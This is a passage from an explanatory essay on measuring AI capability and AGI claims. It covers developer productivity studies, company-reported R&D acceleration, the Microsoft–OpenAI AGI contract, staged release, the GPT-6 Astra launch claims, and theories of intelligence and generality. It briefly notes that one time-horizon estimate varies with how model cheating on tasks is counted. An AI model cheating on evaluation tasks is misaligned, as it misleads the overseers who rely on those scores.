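In November 2026, METR tried another design in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoided most of the earlier problems because everyone had AI and nobody chose the task. However, one task in one field can't show whether the newer model would help a lawyer as much. Because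 the task was fixed in advance, the experiment is also close to a benchmark, except that it tests a person and a model working together.

### More code, slightly more software

Saving time on a task doesn't guarantee more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared how activity changed among developers who adopted AI tools and among similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The increase reached 140% with the addition of interactive agents and 180% with the further addition of autonomous agents.

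The effect shrank at every later stage. MIT Sloan reports an increase of 50% for projects and 30% for releases. More apps appeared in the major app stores, but total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a weak link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic formula with this elasticity, and on the assumption that the two inputs count equally, output is:

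output = [ (A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2 ]^(−1/3)

Here A is the work AI does and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%, to 1.24. If A became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but the 24% gain is not far from the 30% increase in releases.

Matching cannot entirely correct the estimates for developers' choice of when to adopt a tool. Some may adopt one as they start a big project, when their activity would have risen anyway.

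*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, covers a company with a "2x mandate" to double output. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

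Developers can game a mandate like this by splitting one change into two. That doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because changes written by AI were longer than the others, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41. The company accepted them just as often, but this is weaker evidence of quality than it would be if people had checked every change, because the company was letting AI review and approve some of them automatically.

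UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a similar study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which used records from more than 700 companies. After these companies introduced AI agents, they wrote 30% more lines of code, but their rate of completing planned tasks and features did not change significantly. The time from proposing a change to merging it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often. The increase in code may have been so much smaller than among Demirer's developers because a typical company includes many people who hardly use the agents.

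These studies measure whole organisations, so their results depend on more than the model. A company that hired more reviewers might release more software without any improvement in the model, so a small gain in output is compatible with a very capable model. But a small gain also hints at limits in the model's generality. A system that could do everything a programmer does could also review code, settle what customers want and decide when a product is ready, so releases would no longer have to wait for people to do this work. Companies are already handing some reviews to AI. Pull request counts can't show whether that works, but defect rates over the following months might.

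### When the company holds the logs

Outsiders can download a benchmark and run it, but they can't collect a company's usage records. The company decides what to count, what to publish and who does the rating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. That is probably right, but it means the public has to rely on figures the companies choose.

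Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, lists several figures from the company's filing for its stock market launch. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September 2026. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 average, and the value of Claude's internal work had exceeded the monthly cost of staff, excluding stock-based pay, since April. Anthropic calculates that value at the prices it charges customers, so a price rise would increase the calculated value of the same work. Lines of code are also a poor measure of achievement, as the studies of releases suggest. According to an internal study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

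Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, comes closer to measuring capability. It estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

Small rating errors can greatly distort a figure like this. Suppose Claude leads 10% of the work. If the rater correctly counts 90% of that work but also wrongly counts 10% of the rest, the index will be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%. If a newer rater wrongly counts 20% of the rest, the index rises to 27% with no change in the work. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the same rater and having people check a random sample. The Economic Index also changed raters, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says such changes usually have modest effects, but a modest error matters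 more when the true share is small.

Outside inspection is a partial remedy. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

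In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a company may not speed up as much as one person does, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI made 60% of a project 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would take 0.6/12 + 0.4, or 45%, of the original time, which is about 2.2 times faster overall.

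METR measures the pace of improvement with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, so its main number depends on benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. As a result, readers cannot fully check the reasoning, and other researchers cannot repeat the analysis. The assessment is still better than a company's word alone, because METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to share its general conclusions.

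### AGI as a sum of money

Profit seems to avoid these problems, since auditors check it and measuring it doesn't require a definition of intelligence. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit. The definition mattered because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI.

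Profit is a seriously flawed measure of intelligence because it can change when a system's abilities don't. Imagine that a system earns $150 billion a year and costs $40 billion to run, for a profit of $110 billion. A rival then releases an equally good system, and both companies halve their prices. If use stays the same, revenue falls to $75 billion and profit to $35 billion, which puts the system far below the threshold even though it has lost no ability. A narrow product, such as a very profitable search engine or drug, could also pass the threshold without being able to do anything else.

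Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. Microsoft (2025) then announced a revised contract between the two companies, under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

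The panel took the final decision away from a company with a direct interest in the answer. The experts would still have needed a definition of what to look for, and evidence. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement quoted by Willison that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again on 27 April. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI may now offer all its services through any cloud provider, though Microsoft remains its primary one. Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reports that the change ended the companies' AGI agreement. That agreement was the best-known attempt to write an AGI threshold into a contract, and no one ever applied the threshold.

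### Whether the evidence comes too late

A developer has to decide whether a model is safe to release before the public has used it, so outcome statistics can't help with that decision. Experiments can also quickly become outdated. METR's first trial used tools from early 2025, and one participant warned at the time that it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later. When METR published its follow-up in February 2026, it could say only that the effect had probably changed.

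People usually reply that companies can release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected customers, then to everyone. Each stage provides deployment data before the next begins. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such data exist before public release, since staff were already relying on models the public had never seen.

Staged release catches common problems but often misses rare ones. Suppose 1,000 early users have 100 sessions each, and a dangerous failure occurs once in a million sessions. The chance that it appears in those 100,000 sessions is under 10%. If it never appears, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 33,000. After full release, with 10 million sessions a day, a rate of one in a million would produce about ten failures daily.

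Early users also differ from later ones. Customers selected for early access are less likely to attempt a crime, and the Economic Index suggests that people may need months to learn how to get the most out of a model. A short trial could therefore underestimate both what the model can do and what people will eventually try to do with it. Testers can look for dangerous abilities directly by giving the model dangerous tasks under controlled conditions.

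A release stage is useful only if the company can still reverse it. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights, because other people have copies. Staged release also does not prevent harm that a model causes during training or testing, before the first stage.

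## GPT-6 Astra under all three kinds of measurement

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited group of organisations. By 6 September, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive had said that AGI was here. ARC Prize, whose test supplied the most quoted evidence, said it was not making that claim, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed it.

### The claims and the definitions behind them

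Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Brockman named no test, but Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks an AI's ability to use a computer as people do could mark the start of the AGI era. Earlier in the year, he predicted a "jagged" AGI that would be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer (quoted in R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*).

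OpenAI's charter sets a harder standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that handles almost any computer task tolerably could still do most of them worse than a professional. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. Huang gave no definition, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes, though he had given at least two before:

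- In 2023 he described AGI as software that passes tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, according to HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*.
- In March 2026 he said AGI had already arrived, and the definition behind that claim was an AI that builds a billion-dollar company, as Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, explains. The company could be short-lived. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

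The March definition has the same weakness as OpenAI and Microsoft's profit threshold, since a company's value depends on the market as well as on the system that built it. On an earnings call in August, Huang had also called the AGI milestone senseless, TechSpot reports. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Marcus raised the question of Huang's financial incentive. Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, which is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence but doesn't show that he is wrong.

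ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its president, Greg Kamradt, says in a statement on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had effectively reached human level on ARC-AGI-3. Declining to call Astra AGI doesn't contradict that result, because ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of game rather than every skill a human can acquire.

On launch day, Marcus (2026) called the model "pretty impressive" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but said the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. His standard is flexible competence across environments, which he and two colleagues had set out before Astra in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

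Marcus also has a concrete test, which comes from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. After Huang's post, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped develop the more modest definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The objection is fair, because the tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, which hardly anyone could do. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against human-level generality.

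### The evidence for Astra

These are the main results, with figures from as late as November 2026 where available:

| Measure | Astra | Measured by | Harness or setting | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | ARC Prize | Standard | Claude Opus 5: 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | ARC Prize | Provider Adapter | GPT-5.6 Sol: 38.3%, on easier games with similar settings |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 (September) | Epoch AI | Combines scores from many harnesses | Claude Fable 5.2: 174 (November) |
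| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 | 53 (September) | Artificial Analysis | Same setup for all models | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 57 (November) | Artificial Analysis | Maximum effort | Not comparable with version 4.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Reported by OpenAI | Corrected set of 43 problems | About 5% for the best model of July 2025, on the old set |
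| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | Probably OpenAI | With tools | Claude Fable 5.1: 65.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 72.6% | OpenAI | About 40 minutes per task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 65.7%, about 75 minutes |
| Remote Labor Index | 20.8% (November) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Human evaluators | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% |
| OpenAI's agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours | People intervened in over half of the successes | OpenAI | Internal work | Missing |
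| Time horizon | Missing | METR | | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts |

Several of the most impressive numbers come from the company selling the model, though outsiders can check some of them. For example, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared its own test, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, saturated after Astra solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved.

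The deployment evidence is the thinnest. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports the figure for human intervention, which may include agents running other models. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agents failed. It also covers only one company's research, where the users know the model unusually well. Usage records from lawyers, teachers and accountants would be more relevant to a claim of generality.

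The missing time horizon might not have been very informative. METR considered all of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fragile, and the same tasks would probably be even less adequate for measuring Astra. An official score on the ten-ability battery by Hendrycks and colleagues would be more useful, because it would include a test of whether the model can remember something days later, which none of the results in the table measure.

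### Why the rankings differ

Astra scored twice as high as Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 when both used the same harness. It tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many academic fields. Anthropic's later Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as Astra.

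Much of this probably follows from what the tests require. ARC-AGI-3 excludes academic knowledge, while Humanity's Last Exam depends on it. A model that knows more or searches better can score higher on the exam without learning a new game any faster. Some of the 7.8 points may also come from the tools, because one company's search engine may find answers that another's misses.

An average hides such contrasts. A gap of 7.8 points on a benchmark that counts for 10% of an index changes the total by only about 0.8 points, and a small advantage on other benchmarks can cancel that.

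The comparisons also involve three Claude models with different release dates. Fable 5.2's lead over Astra on the Epoch index partly reflects two more months of development. Epoch changed its statistical method in late 2026, so the seven-point gap between Astra's September score and Fable 5.2's November score may not be exact.

The results differ even more on how capable Astra is than on which model is best. Astra solved nearly every problem in a tier that specialists wrote to be extremely hard, but about four in five of its freelance projects would not satisfy a client. Fortune reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, while OpenAI's own figure for AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, is 41.4%. People can therefore cite accurate results either to claim that Astra is AGI or to dispute it.

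### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, tried to avoid this kind of selection. For *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, published on 10 September 2026, it collected tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed for general intelligence and looked for a public result from Astra on each. The list begins with Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass as a person in conversation. It also includes the coffee test, the anytime test, ARC-AGI, METR's time horizon, the ten tasks from Marcus and Brundage's bet, and Nilsson's employment test, which checks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, also on the list, rates a system's breadth separately from its skill.

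The society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. It concluded that Astra's results cover several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly evaluated it on others.

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The society therefore counts the proof as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, not of what Astra can do.

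The society is less strict in its own table, where it relies on "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models, for the imitation game and the Lovelace test. A new model usually keeps its predecessors' abilities, but companies change how models talk and what they refuse, and either change could affect whether a judge mistakes the model for a person. A further problem with the Lovelace test is that a system passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from its design, and nobody can fully explain how a large language model writes even a mediocre poem.

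The list is so broad that it is hard to draw a conclusion from it. Its entries come from incompatible definitions, and it includes robotics and self-driving cars, which Astra was not built for. Counting how many tests Astra passes would give making coffee the same weight as holding a conversation, and the society offers no rule for weighting them. The report also dates from a week after launch and is based largely on OpenAI's figures. It works well as a list of gaps for evaluators to fill.

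### One quantity or many

More data on Astra would fill those gaps, but people could still disagree about what uneven results mean. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many such disputes to an assumption that researchers rarely state.

Realists believe that intelligence is the same computational process in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. On this view, Astra's weak office work is either a measurement error or an engineering problem that more training will fix. Pluralists believe that intelligence consists of many processes, each tied to its setting, with no common scale. They would say that Astra is very good at games and mathematics and much less good at freelance work, and that averaging these results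 would not measure anything.

Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the dispute with desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have walked. This works in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same abstract problem, finding a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that only an observer sees a single problem, because the ant and the person have different bodies, surroundings and needs.

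Under pluralism, every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every surviving species would then qualify, and the word would no longer distinguish anything. Realists have to explain why there should be one best process at all, given that the choice of reference machine can reverse the rankings under Legg and Hutter's definition.

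Few researchers hold either view in full. Oldenburg and colleagues describe a spectrum and place ARC-AGI towards the realist end, although Chollet rejects an absolute scale and ties his definition to tasks that matter to people. Someone can also use Epoch's index without being a realist, because a single number can summarise models usefully even if no single process produces it.

### Measuring breadth instead of intelligence

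*On the Measure of a Model* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes dropping "intelligence" from AI evaluation and measuring generality, or how broadly and reliably a model performs. It first defines generality as average performance over tasks drawn from a stated distribution. This definition doesn't require a hidden quality called intelligence or a permanent list of tasks that represent it.

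An average alone isn't enough, because two models with the same average can fail in different places. Dhar and colleagues therefore arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and write ψ(h) for a model's success rate at each level. They measure how widely its successes are spread:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves, and generality is 1/S. With five tasks of difficulty 1 to 5, the integral becomes a sum:

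| Model | Tasks solved | Average success | S | Generality, 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | 60% | 2.94 | 0.34 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% | 3.16 | 0.32 |

The formula separates A from B as intended. A succeeds up to a certain difficulty and fails beyond it, so a user knows what to expect. B solves the hardest task but fails easier ones. However, C, which solves everything, gets the lowest generality, so the measure makes sense only for models with similar averages.

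It also requires agreement on which tasks are harder. For people, a FrontierMath problem is far harder than an office workflow, and by that ranking Astra looks like model B. Ranking tasks by how hard they are for AI models changes the order, and Astra may then look more like model A.

Dhar and colleagues also show that a bound on the error in predicting performance on new tasks shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks tested. With 100 tasks instead of one, the bound is about ten times tighter. This assumes that the new tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which is doubtful when evaluators choose whatever is easy to grade.

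Their evidence against intelligence tests is weaker. They compared models older than Astra and found that those with higher ARC-AGI scores didn't always do better on LMArena. But LMArena records what voters like, which may have little to do with intelligence or generality.

### Observations that could change minds

Realists can blame any failure on engineering, and strict pluralists can dismiss any comparison between systems as meaningless. Both would have to say beforehand what they expect from the next model in order to learn from it.

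A training experiment could test both the realist and pluralist views. Suppose a developer trains a model only on unfamiliar games until it learns new ones much faster, then gives it unfamiliar problems in law, chemistry and music. If it learns no faster in those fields, the games did not measure a universal capacity, and realists should lose confidence. If it improves in all three without new material from them, pluralists have to explain what the fields have in common. Astra's success in DiG-bench, where it discovered hidden rules in strings of symbols, slightly supports the realist view, but hidden-rule puzzles in two formats are still similar tasks.

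Rankings could also provide evidence against general intelligence being a single quantity, if models released in the same month continue to change places from one test to another even with the same tools and budget. Pluralism would be harder to defend if a model's score on unfamiliar puzzles predicted how quickly it learns a new job better than its release date or its average on other benchmarks did.

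Supporters of the generality proposal make no claim about hidden causes, so these results would affect their position less. They should reconsider it if a small, fixed set of tasks predicted performance on new kinds of work better than a broad sample did, because that would justify the permanent task list they want to abandon.
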